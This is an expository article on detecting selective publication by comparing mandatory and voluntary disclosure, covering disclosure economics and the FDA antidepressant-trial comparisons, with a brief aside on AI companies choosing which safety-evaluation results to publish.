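# Detecting Selective Publication by Comparing Mandatory and Voluntary Disclosure

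## Selective publication and how disclosure rules expose it

Selective publication, which medical researchers and statisticians also call publication bias, is the practice of releasing or withholding a whole study depending on its result. It makes a field's published record a biased sample of its research, usually one in which treatments look more effective and hypotheses better supported than they are. Journal readers cannot observe it directly because they don't see the unpublished studies. Researchers therefore look for it by comparing results released voluntarily with results that a rule required people to report, or by searching the reported results for statistical signs that others are missing.

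Psychologists and statisticians had suspected selective publication since at least the 1950s. *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (1979), by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, gave the problem its best-known name and described an extreme case. If a whole field studies effects that do not exist, about 5% of its studies will still appear to find something by chance, under the usual statistical convention. If journals print those 5% and the other 95% stay in laboratory file drawers, the literature will look unanimous but be entirely wrong. Starting from this case, Rosenthal calculated how many unseen null results it would take to overturn the overall conclusion of a body of published findings.

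### Some statistical terms

An effect size is the size of the difference that a study measures, such as the gap in average symptom scores between patients on a drug and patients on a placebo. Researchers often divide it by the spread of individual scores to compare studies that used different scales. When the outcome is an event, such as recovery or death, they may report a relative risk, which is the probability of the event in one group divided by its probability in the other. A relative risk of 1 means no difference. An odds ratio makes the same comparison using odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. It lies further from 1 than the relative risk does.

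The standard error of an estimate measures how much the estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new participants, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The z-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error; small samples use the closely related t-statistic. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the true effect were zero. By convention, a result is statistically significant when its p-value is below 5%, which corresponds to a z-statistic above 1.96 or below −1.96. Here, a positive result is a statistically significant one in the direction the sponsor or author hoped for, and all other results are non-positive.

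*When is p-hacking detectable?* (Faridani 2025) gives the standard model of an honest literature: each reported statistic is the true effect, measured in standard errors, plus a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Under this model, selective publication exaggerates even real effects. If the true effect equals one standard error, only about 17% of studies will come out positive, and their average z-statistic will be about 2.5. A reader who sees only those studies will think the effect is about two and a half times as large as it is.

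### Forms of selective reporting

Selective publication acts on whole studies. Scargle, in *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference*, says bias exists if a study's chance of reaching the literature depends on its results. People make decisions at each step between finishing a study and seeing it in print, and the result can influence any of these decisions without anyone intending to deceive. Sparks (2009), in *Prying Open the File Drawer*, describes the motives. Researchers who expected a drug to work may blame a disappointing trial on flaws in its method that they would have overlooked in a successful one. Researchers also rarely advance their careers by showing what fails, while companies have shareholders to satisfy and editors have subscribers to keep.

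The best evidence of selective publication comes from studies that follow research projects from approval onwards. Dwan, Gamble and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias*, reviewed 20 such cohorts, 15 of which had evidence on the publication of whole studies, and found strong evidence that significant results make publication more likely. They also report that research without significant results takes longer to appear. A missing study may therefore be delayed rather than withheld, and any count of missing studies depends on how long researchers waited before counting.

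Selective outcome reporting occurs within published studies. A clinical trial may measure dozens of things, and its protocol (the plan written in advance) names one or a few as primary outcomes, the main measures for judging the result. Authors who have seen the data can promote a measurement that came out well or drop one that came out badly. *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (Chan et al., 2004) compared the protocols of 102 trials approved in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg with the resulting articles. In 62% of the trials, at least one primary outcome had been changed, added or omitted. The odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for significant efficacy outcomes as for non-significant ones, and 4.7 times as high for significant harm outcomes as for non-significant ones. Of the 49 trialists who answered when asked about unreported outcomes,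 42 denied that any existed, although the protocols showed otherwise.

*Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis in which researchers applied eight definitions of a single outcome, bleeding, to one trial. Depending on the definition, the odds ratio ranged from 0.23, a large apparent benefit, to 0.94, almost none, and the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.89. Prieto and colleagues estimate that about a third of trials have some mismatch between planned and published outcomes, but they caution that a mismatch alone does not establish bias. Investigators sometimes change an outcome for good scientific reasons before they have seen any results.

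Spin, the medical literature's term for favourable wording of an unfavourable result, leaves the numbers unchanged. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (de Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2018) cites an article that concluded the antidepressant fluoxetine had outperformed placebo, although the primary outcome missed significance (p = 0.10). *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron and colleagues, 2010) examined 72 trials with non-significant primary outcomes, all published in one month, and found spin in the conclusions of 42 of the abstracts. A careful reader can get past spin by ignoring the abstract and reading the results, but cannot do this for a trial that was never published.

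P-hacking, or reanalyzing data until a result is significant, creates positive results that an analysis fixed in advance would not have produced. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, define it as anything a researcher does to turn a non-significant p-value into a significant one. They limit the term to work on a single dataset, which distinguishes it from choosing which studies to publish. It overlaps with selective outcome reporting when the researcher tries one measurement after another. One test of a non-existent effect has a 5% chance of a false positive. Ten independent tests have a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of producing at least one. Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulations with ten uncorrelated outcomes gave roughly the same rate, and larger samples did not reduce it.

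Small liberties in collecting and analyzing data can greatly raise the false-positive rate when combined. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated a researcher who could choose between two outcome measures, collect ten more observations per group if the first test found no significant effect, adjust for gender or not, and drop one of three experimental conditions. The false-positive rate was 9.5% with only the first liberty, 7.7% with only the second, and 60.7% with all four. To illustrate this, they also ran a real experiment with 20 students and reported, truthfully but incompletely, that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made people almost a year and a half younger.

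### Why the published record cannot settle the matter

Suppose researchers in one field complete 200 studies, of which 100 are positive, and journals publish 95 of the positive studies and 40 of the others. About 70% of the published studies (95 of 135) are then positive. In a second field, 70% of all studies really are positive, and journals publish every study. A reader who has only the journals sees the same share of positive results in both fields.

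Write q for the share of all completed studies that are positive, a for the publication probability of a positive study, and b for that of a non-positive one. Then:

positive share of published studies = q × a / (q × a + (1 − q) × b)

With q = 0.5, a = 0.95 and b = 0.40, this gives 0.475 / 0.675, or about 0.70. The formula is simpler when written as odds. The odds that a published study is positive equal the odds among all studies multiplied by a / b. Here a / b, the relative risk of publication, is 2.375. The reader observes only the published share and doesn't know q or a / b, so many combinations of the two fit equally well. A field in which 60% of studies are positive would also show 70% in print if positive studies were about 1.6 times as likely to be published.

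The publication probability need not jump at the line between positive and non-positive. In general it is a function p(z) of the z-statistic, and if f(z) is the distribution of z-statistics over all completed studies, the distribution over published ones is

p(z) × f(z) / (average of p over all completed studies)

Selection does harm when p depends on the result z. If p is the same for every z, it cancels, and the published studies are a fair sample, however few there are. For example, a journal that printed a random tenth of all research would not mislead readers about the share of positive results.

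The full distribution of z-statistics can sometimes reveal selection when the share of positive results cannot, but Faridani proves that some forms of selection cannot be detected even from the full distribution. In one of his examples, researchers run two tests of the same effect and report the larger statistic. If the true effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the reported statistics have exactly the distribution that honest researchers would produce in a field with larger effects, so more data would not help distinguish the two cases.

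Selective publication is not always a mistake. In *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017), Andrews and Kasy point out that if policymakers act on what they read and can read only a limited amount, an editor who shares their aims may do best to favour surprising findings. That argument is about what to publish, but readers who want to estimate an effect from the published studies still need to know the publication probability, especially if editors follow such a policy.

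### What a disclosure rule adds

A disclosure rule supplies the missing second piece of information. Suppose a law requires the release of every result in the 200-study field. Both a and b rise to 1, and the positive share of the visible record falls from 70% to 50%. Anyone who sees both figures can compare the odds of a positive result, which were 2.375 before the rule and are 1 after it, and infer that positive studies had been about 2.4 times as likely to be published.

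The inference assumes that the rule changes the probability of publication but not the true effects, the choice of studies or the way researchers conduct them. If that assumption fails, the comparison can understate or overstate past selection. If sponsors who can no longer hide a failure abandon 40 of the 200 studies because they correctly expect them to fail, 100 of the remaining 160 will be positive, or 62.5%, and the comparison will understate how much selection there used to be. If the rule instead makes researchers commit to their analysis in advance, and 20 of the 100 positive results had depended on p-hacking, the share will fall to 40%, and attributing the whole fall to withheld studies will overstate the selection.

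It also matters what the rule requires. Discussions of transparency tend to run together three duties, which give outsiders very different things.

Registration rules require a study's sponsor to enter it in a public list, with its planned main outcome, before the results are known. In 2004 several leading medical journals announced that they would refuse unregistered company-sponsored trials, a policy that took effect in 2005. The United States has required registration of most drug trials by law since 2007, though according to de Vries and colleagues the law leaves out early trials in healthy volunteers and trials of behavioural treatments such as psychotherapy. Outsiders can use registration to count the studies but not to learn their results. In the 200-study field, they would know that 65 studies were missing but not that 60 of those were non-positive, so the true positive share could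 lie anywhere from 47.5% to 80%. Registration also doesn't ensure publication. De Vries and colleagues cite a finding that only about half of the trials on the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, were published within two years of completion. Anyone who checks the registry can see when an outcome has been switched, although *Comparison of primary endpoints between publications, registries, and protocols*, on cancer trials, notes that outcome switching remained common among registered trials.

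When companies report trial results to a regulator in confidence, only the regulator sees the full results. A company that wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in support, specify its methods of analysis and hand over the raw data. Sparks observes that the doctors who will prescribe the drug have no such access. The regulator would know that 50% of the studies were positive, while doctors would read a literature in which 70% were. Researchers can use the regulator's files to detect selective publication only if someone gives them access.

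The duty to publish results applies to everyone. It is the only one of the three that by itself brings the visible share to 50%, and only if sponsors comply. It doesn't prevent spin, because a company can publish every number and still describe them more favorably than they warrant.

Researchers have used these duties to make several kinds of comparison. Some compare a complete list of the studies in a domain, with their results, to what journals published, as Erick Turner and colleagues did in 2008 with the FDA's records on antidepressants. Others compare a field before and after disclosure became compulsory, or compare studies that sponsors chose to publish with studies reported regardless of result. Where no rule has required disclosure, statisticians work from the reported results alone, for instance with selection models, which estimate the probability of publication from the pattern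 of published findings.

AI companies run safety evaluations on their own models to test for dangerous capabilities or tendencies and to check whether safeguards hold. They largely decide for themselves which results to publish, often in the system card, the report that accompanies a model's release. Like the journal reader above, someone who reads a series of reassuring results in these reports cannot tell whether the models are safe or the companies left out unfavorable results.

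## What economic theory and consumer markets say about silence

A reader who suspects that someone is withholding a result can assume that it is bad. In the early 1980s, economists showed that, under certain conditions, this suspicion is enough to make sellers disclose every result, even if no law requires it. They call the process unravelling because the group of silent sellers shrinks from the top, as those with the best results disclose first and the next best follow. If unravelling always worked, selective publication would not last, and readers would learn almost nothing new from mandatory disclosure.

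### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with closed boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and may withhold it but may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have charged more by saying "at least three". By the same reasoning, buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

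Suppose five sellers have goods of qualities 1 to 5. Buyers will pay a dollar per unit of quality, and when a seller is silent, they pay at that rate for the average quality of all the silent sellers' goods.

| Round | Qualities still silent | Price of a silent seller's good | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | $3.00 | 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | $2.00 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | $1.50 | 2 |
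| 4 | 1 | $1.00 | nobody |

The seller of quality 1 gets $1 whether she speaks or not, so buyers know every seller's quality. The rounds only make the reasoning easier to follow, because Grossman's buyers can work out in advance, without any experience of the market, who would gain by keeping quiet. His general proof supposes that sellers of two different qualities make the same statement and so get the same price. Rational buyers would pay a price between the two goods' values, so the better seller would earn more by stating her exact quality. Sellers of different qualities therefore cannot make the same statement or both stay silent.

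This holds when good sellers compete to set themselves apart from bad ones. Grossman's main result is that it also holds for a monopolist whom buyers have never dealt with before and will never deal with again.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion with a "persuasion game." A salesman has several pieces of data about his product and can report or conceal each one but cannot falsify any. Milgrom considers only outcomes in which the buyer responds sensibly to every report the salesman might make, which excludes, for example, a buyer who has decided to ignore everything he hears. In all such outcomes, the salesman discloses everything that bears on the purchase.

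The argument depends on these assumptions:

- The seller knows the quality of the good, and buyers know that she knows it.
- Sellers cannot lie, because buyers can check what they say or because the law punishes false statements.
- Disclosure costs nothing.
- Buyers know what the seller could have disclosed, and assume the worst when she does not disclose it.

### How silence survives

In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. In his model, a manager has information about an asset's value and decides whether to disclose it based on how it would affect the market price. The manager discloses only news that is better than a certain threshold. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarizes the main result, which is that the threshold rises with the fixed cost of disclosure.

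Suppose each of the five sellers must spend $1.20 to disclose. When all are silent the price is $3, and only the seller of quality 5 gains by disclosing, since she keeps $3.80. The other four are worth $2.50 on average, so the seller of quality 4, who would keep $2.80, discloses next. The remaining three are worth $2 on average, so the seller of quality 3, who would keep only $1.80, stays silent and the process stops. If the cost falls to $0.80, she discloses too, leaving only qualities 1 and 2 silent.

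The cost of disclosure can be the value of the information to competitors rather than a fee. In *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides on the model, Zhu points out that this kind of cost could decline over time. Managers would then release middling news late, which could help explain delays in company accounts. According to Richarson, a later model of Verrecchia's has a lower disclosure threshold when the information is more precise, because withholding precise information does the company more damage.

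Ronald Dye's model of 1985 leaves buyers unsure whether the seller has anything to disclose. Imagine 100 sellers, 20 of each quality. Half the sellers of each quality have never measured it, and they cannot prove that they haven't. The 50 ignorant sellers are silent because they have nothing to say, and their goods have an average quality of 3. Ten sellers who know that their quality is 1 and ten who know that it is 2 can hide among them. The price of a silent seller's good is then

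(50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 70 = $2.57

Sellers who know their quality is 3 or more do better by disclosing, and those who know it is 1 or 2 do better by staying silent. If only 10 of the 100 sellers were ignorant of their quality, silence would be worth $1.71, and only sellers who knew their quality was 1 would still hide it. Of the ways unravelling fails, this one is closest to the file drawer, because journal readers usually cannot tell a study that nobody ran from one that somebody ran and put away. Registration lets them tell the two apart.

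Buyers may also fail to infer the worst. If they treat every silent seller as average and keep paying $3, the process ends after its first round. Sellers of quality 4 and 5 disclose, and sellers of quality 1 and 2 are paid more than their goods are worth. Grossman notes a related problem in a footnote. A house can have so many possible defects that a buyer may not know what to ask about, and a buyer who hasn't thought of a defect won't be suspicious when the seller doesn't mention it.

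Milgrom examined one more obstacle, a buyer who can absorb only some of the data. If the salesman holds N independent results and the buyer can take in only k, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k best. The buyer is not deceived, because he assumes each unreported result is no better than the worst reported one, but he never learns what the others were. Readers of a short article about a clinical trial with dozens of outcomes face much the same problem. Milgrom's buyer knows how many results exist, and Milgrom suggested that others study a buyer who doesn't.

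### Evidence from supermarkets, restaurants and the laboratory

Salad dressing is a favourable test of unravelling, because nutrition labels are cheap and shoppers can trust them. Before the US Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made labels compulsory on most foods, companies chose whether to print them. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) used label information and supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label, but most higher-fat dressings did not.

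Sellers of the leanest dressings had disclosed their fat content, as theory predicts, but many fattier dressings remained unlabelled. Fat content still varied widely among these, and Mathios found that the fattiest lost significant sales once they had to carry labels. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about every unlabelled dressing, the new labels would have given them no reason to stop buying the fattiest ones. Shoppers may have underestimated the fat in unlabelled dressings as a group, or they may have judged the group correctly without knowing which dressings were fattiest. Sales of the leanest unlabelled dressings could help distinguish these explanations, because they should have risen after labelling if shoppers had judged the group correctly.

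Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. The county had graded restaurants before then, according to the Transparency Policy Project, but now restaurants had to show customers the grade. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, concluded that the cards raised inspection scores, made demand sensitive to changes in a restaurant's hygiene, and reduced hospitalizations for foodborne illness. The last finding is the least secure, since illness rises and falls for many reasons besides restaurant hygiene, and later researchers have disputed it.

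The change in demand bears most directly on unravelling, because customers would have had little reason to react to the cards if they had already been drawing the right conclusions from a restaurant's silence about its inspections. The Transparency Policy Project reports that 58% of restaurants received an A when the programme began and 83% did by 2003, so someone who saw only the 2003 grades would badly underestimate how many restaurants had fallen short before the cards appeared. Jin and Leslie also found that customers switching to cleaner restaurants did not fully explain the health improvement, which suggests that some kitchens became cleaner. Better grades need not mean better quality, though. In an article from his business school (Stanford GSB, 2005), Leslie cautioned that American health insurance organizations, if graded in the same way, might work towards the grade even where its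 criteria were poor.

Neither market lets a researcher observe what buyers believed about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, measured such beliefs in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then responded to the disclosure or the silence. The experimenters recorded both players' choices and what each believed about the other.

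In a laboratory game, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Senders could disclose freely and receivers knew that there was something to disclose, so receivers' beliefs are the natural explanation for why unravelling failed. Because the stakes were small, the game may exaggerate the mistakes people make over large purchases, but few real readers get the feedback that corrected the receivers' beliefs. A doctor who prescribes a drug because of two published trials will rarely find out that there was a third. A column at VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that policymakers should teach customers how to interpret silence.

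### When compulsion discourages testing

The sellers in Grossman's model know the quality of their goods from the start. Real companies often have to test a product to learn how good or safe it is, and a company that must publish whatever it finds may prefer not to test. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will test and disclose if disclosure is voluntary but might not if it is mandatory, a result they called a paradox.

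The reasoning is easiest to see when testing is free. Under voluntary disclosure, a seller loses nothing by testing because she can hide a bad result. Buyers therefore expect every seller to have tested and treat silence as a bad result, which leads to unravelling. Under a mandatory rule that everyone obeys, buyers know that a silent seller has not tested. They pay her the average price, so she has little reason to test.

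The market of 100 sellers shows how large the effect can be. A seller who stayed silent there received $2.57. A seller who tested her product had a three in five chance of finding a quality of 3, 4 or 5 and disclosing it, and otherwise she stayed silent and received $2.57. Her average return was $3.43, so she would have paid up to $0.86 for the test. Under mandatory disclosure, an untested seller receives $3, and a tested seller receives between $1 and $5, which also averages $3. The test no longer raises the price a seller can expect, so she will skip it if it costs anything.

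Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyzed a more realistic version. Each firm sells a product that may harm consumers, and it can learn the expected harm, h, by paying for a test. Test costs differ between firms. Write π(h) for the profit a firm makes when consumers believe the harm is h, m for the average harm across all products, and s for the harm that consumers infer from silence when disclosure is voluntary. With E for the average over all possible values of h, a test is worth

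E[π(h)] − π(m) under mandatory disclosure

E[the larger of π(h) and π(s)] − π(s) under voluntary disclosure

Testing is worth more to a firm under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure, for two reasons. A firm that may keep quiet can escape the consequences of a bad result, and a firm that has not tested earns less under voluntary disclosure because consumers suspect it of hiding something (s is greater than m). Testing still has value under mandatory disclosure, because a firm that knows the harm can set a better price, so some firms will continue to test, but fewer than under voluntary disclosure.

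Mandatory disclosure has two advantages that offset some of this loss. Consumers learn about bad results and avoid products that aren't worth buying. They also stop suspecting firms that never tested of hiding bad results, and buy from them when it makes sense to. The loss arises because some firms that would have tested and announced good news under voluntary disclosure no longer test, so some people miss products they would have been glad to buy. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either regime can be better for society, but say they found no simple condition that determines which.

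In this comparison, mandatory disclosure does the most harm when testing is optional, when many firms have test costs between the two values above, and when good news would bring in many new buyers. It does little harm when firms would test anyway, for instance because they cannot design the product without testing. Polinsky and Shavell consider mandatory disclosure plainly better for information that firms already hold.

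Counting results gives a rough idea of the tradeoff between disclosure and testing. In the 100-seller market under voluntary disclosure, 50 sellers know their quality, of whom 30 announce it and 20 hide it. Under a mandatory rule, buyers will see more results than before if the rule deters less than 40% of the testing, leaving more than 30 sellers who still test. Even if it deters more, buyers will see some bad results where they previously saw none. But a count gives every result equal weight, and for a dangerous product the 20 hidden results may matter more than the 30 announced ones.

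Firms may also test too little under a mandatory rule because they receive only part of the benefit of testing. Polinsky and Shavell show that when demand is linear, a test is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society. Letting firms hide bad results encourages testing, as a subsidy would, but buyers don't learn about those results.

If a firm must compensate consumers for any harm its product causes, whether or not it was careless, consumers have no reason to care about the risk, and Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure are equivalent. If consumers can also protect themselves, for example by taking a drug only with meals, such a firm gains by disclosing even unfavourable information, because their precautions reduce what it has to pay. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, model companies that risk a lawsuit if they fail to disclose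 bad news. The threat makes companies less likely to disclose good news, because investors have less reason to be suspicious of a quiet company. Marinovic and Varas nevertheless conclude that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors.

Grossman had a different objection, that disclosure laws may produce too much disclosure. A buyer who suffers a loss can sue the seller for leaving out a material fact, so sellers protect themselves by disclosing enormous amounts, much of it irrelevant, and buyers struggle to find what matters. He thought buyers were better off without such laws when disclosing the important facts is free, but he urged readers to treat this advice with extreme caution because his theorem fails once disclosure has a cost.

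One objection to the argument about testing is that governments can require the tests too. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a government able to regulate testing perfectly should also require disclosure. Los Angeles comes close to this arrangement. Restaurants there receive two or three unannounced inspections a year, about 75,000 in total in 2003, and none can keep its record clean by refusing inspection. This requires a sizable enforcement budget. Similarly, drug companies must run trials of a new drug before they can sell it in the United States.

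The reply is weaker where regulators do not know which tests to ask for. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and need not test how long brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes but not whether its smoke is poisonous. A firm can comply with rules like these and still avoid the test most likely to embarrass it. This problem matters more in a new field such as AI, where developers design many of the safety evaluations themselves.

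### What should change when disclosure becomes mandatory

If unravelling was already complete, a new disclosure law should make little difference, because it would reveal only the worst results, which buyers would already have assumed. If unravelling was incomplete, the newly disclosed results should be worse on average than those sellers had volunteered, and buyers should react to them.

How prices or sales change once disclosure becomes mandatory should also help to explain why sellers had been silent. When disclosure cost $1.20, the sellers of quality 1, 2 and 3 each received $2. Under a mandatory rule, buyers pay them $1, $2 and $3, so one loses, one gains and the average stays the same. When buyers were unsure who had tested, the price paid to silent sellers who knew their quality falls from $2.57 to an average of $1.50, while the price paid to those who still have not tested rises to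 $3. When buyers were naive, the prices paid to sellers of quality 1 and 2 fall from $3 to their true value, and no seller gains. Prices for the worst products fall in all three cases, so a researcher needs data on the whole group that used to be silent to tell the cases apart.

The amount of testing should fall as well, unless the law also requires tests. Suppose 35 of the 50 sellers who used to test still do, and that they are typical of the 50. The record will then contain 21 results of quality 3 or more, down from 30, and 14 lower ones, up from none, even though no product has changed. If the sellers who stop testing are instead those who expected bad results, fewer than 14 low results will appear, just as when sponsors abandon studies they expect to fail.

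Companies may also change what they sell, as the Los Angeles restaurants appear to have done, or leave the market. *The Effect of Standardized Information on Firm Survival and Marketing Strategies*, a paper on compulsory nutrition labels, lists firm exit among the possible unintended consequences of such rules and reports that large firms had an advantage in responding to them. Both kinds of change make the products on sale after a law look better than those sold before it. Researchers can avoid these problems by studying test results that companies obtained before the rule took effect, because the rule cannot have influenced whether they ran the tests or what they found.

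## Comparing the complete file of studies with what was published

Drug regulators hold results of this kind because companies had to report trials to the FDA long before they had to report them to the public. Researchers with access to the FDA's records can compare what a company reported to the agency with what appeared in journals.

This design needs a complete file, which is a list of all the studies begun or submitted in some domain, with their results, compiled independently of publication. Researchers record each study's planned main outcome and its result from the file, then search for a matching article. This lets them count how often positive and non-positive studies were published, which a journal reader could only guess. Where an article exists, they compare its main result with the one in the file to look for selective outcome reporting.

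### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) applied this design to 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. Turner had earlier reviewed drug applications at the agency. The file covered 74 short-term, randomized, placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA's reviews of the four newest drugs were on its website. For the other eight, the researchers used paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

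Companies can do little to slant the results in this file, because they must keep to the analysis they specified in advance and FDA statisticians check the figures against the raw data. Turner and colleagues used the FDA's judgment of each trial's primary outcome as their standard. Some trials missed their primary outcome but succeeded on several secondary ones. The FDA judged these neither positive nor clearly negative, and the researchers classified them as questionable.

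The researchers looked for articles in databases and in the reference lists of reviews, then asked the companies, eventually by certified letter with a deadline for replying. Few articles named a primary outcome, so they treated the first comparison of drug and placebo in an article's results as its main finding.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, against the FDA's verdict | No article found |
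|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of these looked positive. The FDA had judged 37 of those 48 positive, but not the other 11. A doctor who read every article would have concluded that 94% of the trials had succeeded (48 of 51), whereas the FDA had judged 51% positive (38 of 74).

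If the 51 articles had all agreed with the FDA, 37 of them (73%) would have reported a positive trial. Missing trials therefore account for the rise from 51% to 73%, and misleading articles for the rise from 73% to 94%. Nine of the 11 misleading articles left out the non-significant primary result, and the other two gave more prominence to a more favourable one.

The same counts can be used in the formula from the first section. Of the positive trials, 97% (37 of 38) were published, compared with 39% (14 of 36) of the non-positive ones, so positive trials were about 2.5 times as likely to be published. Turner and colleagues report a higher ratio, 11.7, because they counted only trials that were published in articles that agreed with the FDA. Only 8% (3 of 36) of the non-positive trials met both conditions.

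### How much better the drugs looked

Turner and colleagues also calculated an effect size for each drug, first from the FDA's data and then from the articles. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The percentages below come from unrounded figures.

| Drug | FDA data | Journal articles | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nefazodone | 0.26 | 0.44 | 69% |
| Sertraline | 0.26 | 0.42 | 64% |
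| Mirtazapine | 0.35 | 0.57 | 61% |
| Bupropion, sustained release | 0.17 | 0.27 | 55% |
| Paroxetine | 0.42 | 0.59 | 40% |
| Duloxetine | 0.30 | 0.40 | 33% |
| Venlafaxine | 0.40 | 0.51 | 28% |
| Venlafaxine, extended release | 0.40 | 0.51 | 27% |
| Citalopram | 0.24 | 0.30 | 25% |
| Escitalopram | 0.31 | 0.36 | 16% |
| Fluoxetine | 0.26 | 0.29 | 14% |
| Paroxetine, controlled release | 0.32 | 0.36 | 11% |
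| All drugs | 0.31 | 0.41 | 32% |

Every drug looked more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data, some by far more than others, so the articles could also mislead a doctor choosing between drugs. Sertraline appears slightly more effective than duloxetine in the articles and slightly less effective in the FDA's data, though both differences are too small to mean much by themselves.

In the FDA's data, the average effect was 0.15 for the unpublished trials and 0.37 for the published ones. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore raised the overall apparent effect from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way the articles presented the published trials raised it further, to 0.41.

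Turner and colleagues warn that such errors also undermine later research. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. A researcher who planned a trial around an effect size of 0.41 when the true one was 0.31 would recruit only about 57% of the patients needed, and might wrongly conclude that the drug did not work.

All 12 drugs still beat placebo when the researchers pooled the FDA's data. The journals exaggerated the benefit of drugs that did have one.

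### Other explanations for the gap

The comparison treats the FDA's verdict as the truth, but a trial can miss significance by chance even when the drug works. Turner and colleagues do not claim that the analysis a company agreed with the FDA is always the best one, but it has the advantage that the company chose it before seeing the data. The questionable trials are the easiest to argue about, but a large gap remains without them, with 61% of trials positive according to the FDA (38 of 62) and 93% according to the journals (42 of 45). Readers might also object that a careful doctor would have found the true primary result in the two articles that gave it less prominence, but counting those two as honest reports lowers the journals' figure only to 90%.

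Turner and colleagues excluded articles that covered several trials, and they acknowledge that they probably counted as unpublished some trials that had appeared in such articles. If these articles had accurately reported 11 of the 22 non-positive trials that had no article of their own, the journals' figure would be 77% (48 of 62), still far above 51%.

A company may also have good reasons not to publish a trial, such as a flaw in how its investigators ran it. In PsychiatryOnline, John March, a psychiatrist at Duke University, blamed poor trials for many of the disappointing results. He said that patients on placebo improved a great deal in many of the unpublished trials, which makes it hard to show that the drug adds anything. If companies had withheld trials only for poor quality, they should have withheld more of the positive ones, yet only one of the 38 positive trials went unpublished.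 March's argument partly explains this, since the flaw he describes would itself make a trial fail. It does not explain why 11 non-positive trials were published as positive. Turner and colleagues add that the companies had ample resources and wrote their protocols to international guidelines, and that the companies owed the patients who took part a public reason for not publishing.

Delay is a weak explanation for the missing articles. The median approval date for the 12 drugs was August 1996, more than a decade before the study, so there had been plenty of time to publish most of them.

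The file does not show whether companies never submitted the unpublished trials or journals rejected them, and Turner and colleagues say they cannot tell. The answer makes no difference to a doctor estimating how well the drugs work, but it matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, because a rule for journals will not help if companies never send them the articles.

### Newer antidepressants

In a 2022 follow-up, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013: desvenlafaxine, vilazodone, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine. The file held 30 trials with 13,747 patients. The FDA judged 15 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, journals reported seven as non-positive and two as positive, and six were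 not published.

By the same count as before, 71% of trials in the journals looked positive (17 of 24), against 50% in the FDA's file. The gap had shrunk from 43 percentage points to 21. Accurate reporting of non-positive trials rose from 11% to 47%. The older figure is 4 of 37 trials in the 2022 article and 3 of 36 in the 2008 one, a difference too small to affect the comparison. For trials with the same outcome, the odds of accurate reporting were 6.6 times as high for the newer drugs, but there were so few trials that the data fit anything from 1.6 to 26 times.

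The remaining problems all concerned two drugs. Journals published two trials of vilazodone, both positive. The FDA had seven, five of which were not positive. One review article that drew on the FDA's file called those five "astonishingly unfavorable". Vilazodone's effect size was 0.28 in the journal articles and 0.16 in the FDA's data.

The company behind desvenlafaxine left one non-positive trial unpublished and combined two others in a single article with a positive conclusion. Combining trials can be legitimate, since it gives a more precise estimate. But the published analysis also handled patients who had dropped out differently than planned. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the planned analysis, the result was far from significant (p = 0.27). The article did report the two trials' separate non-significant results, starting on the fifth page of its results section.

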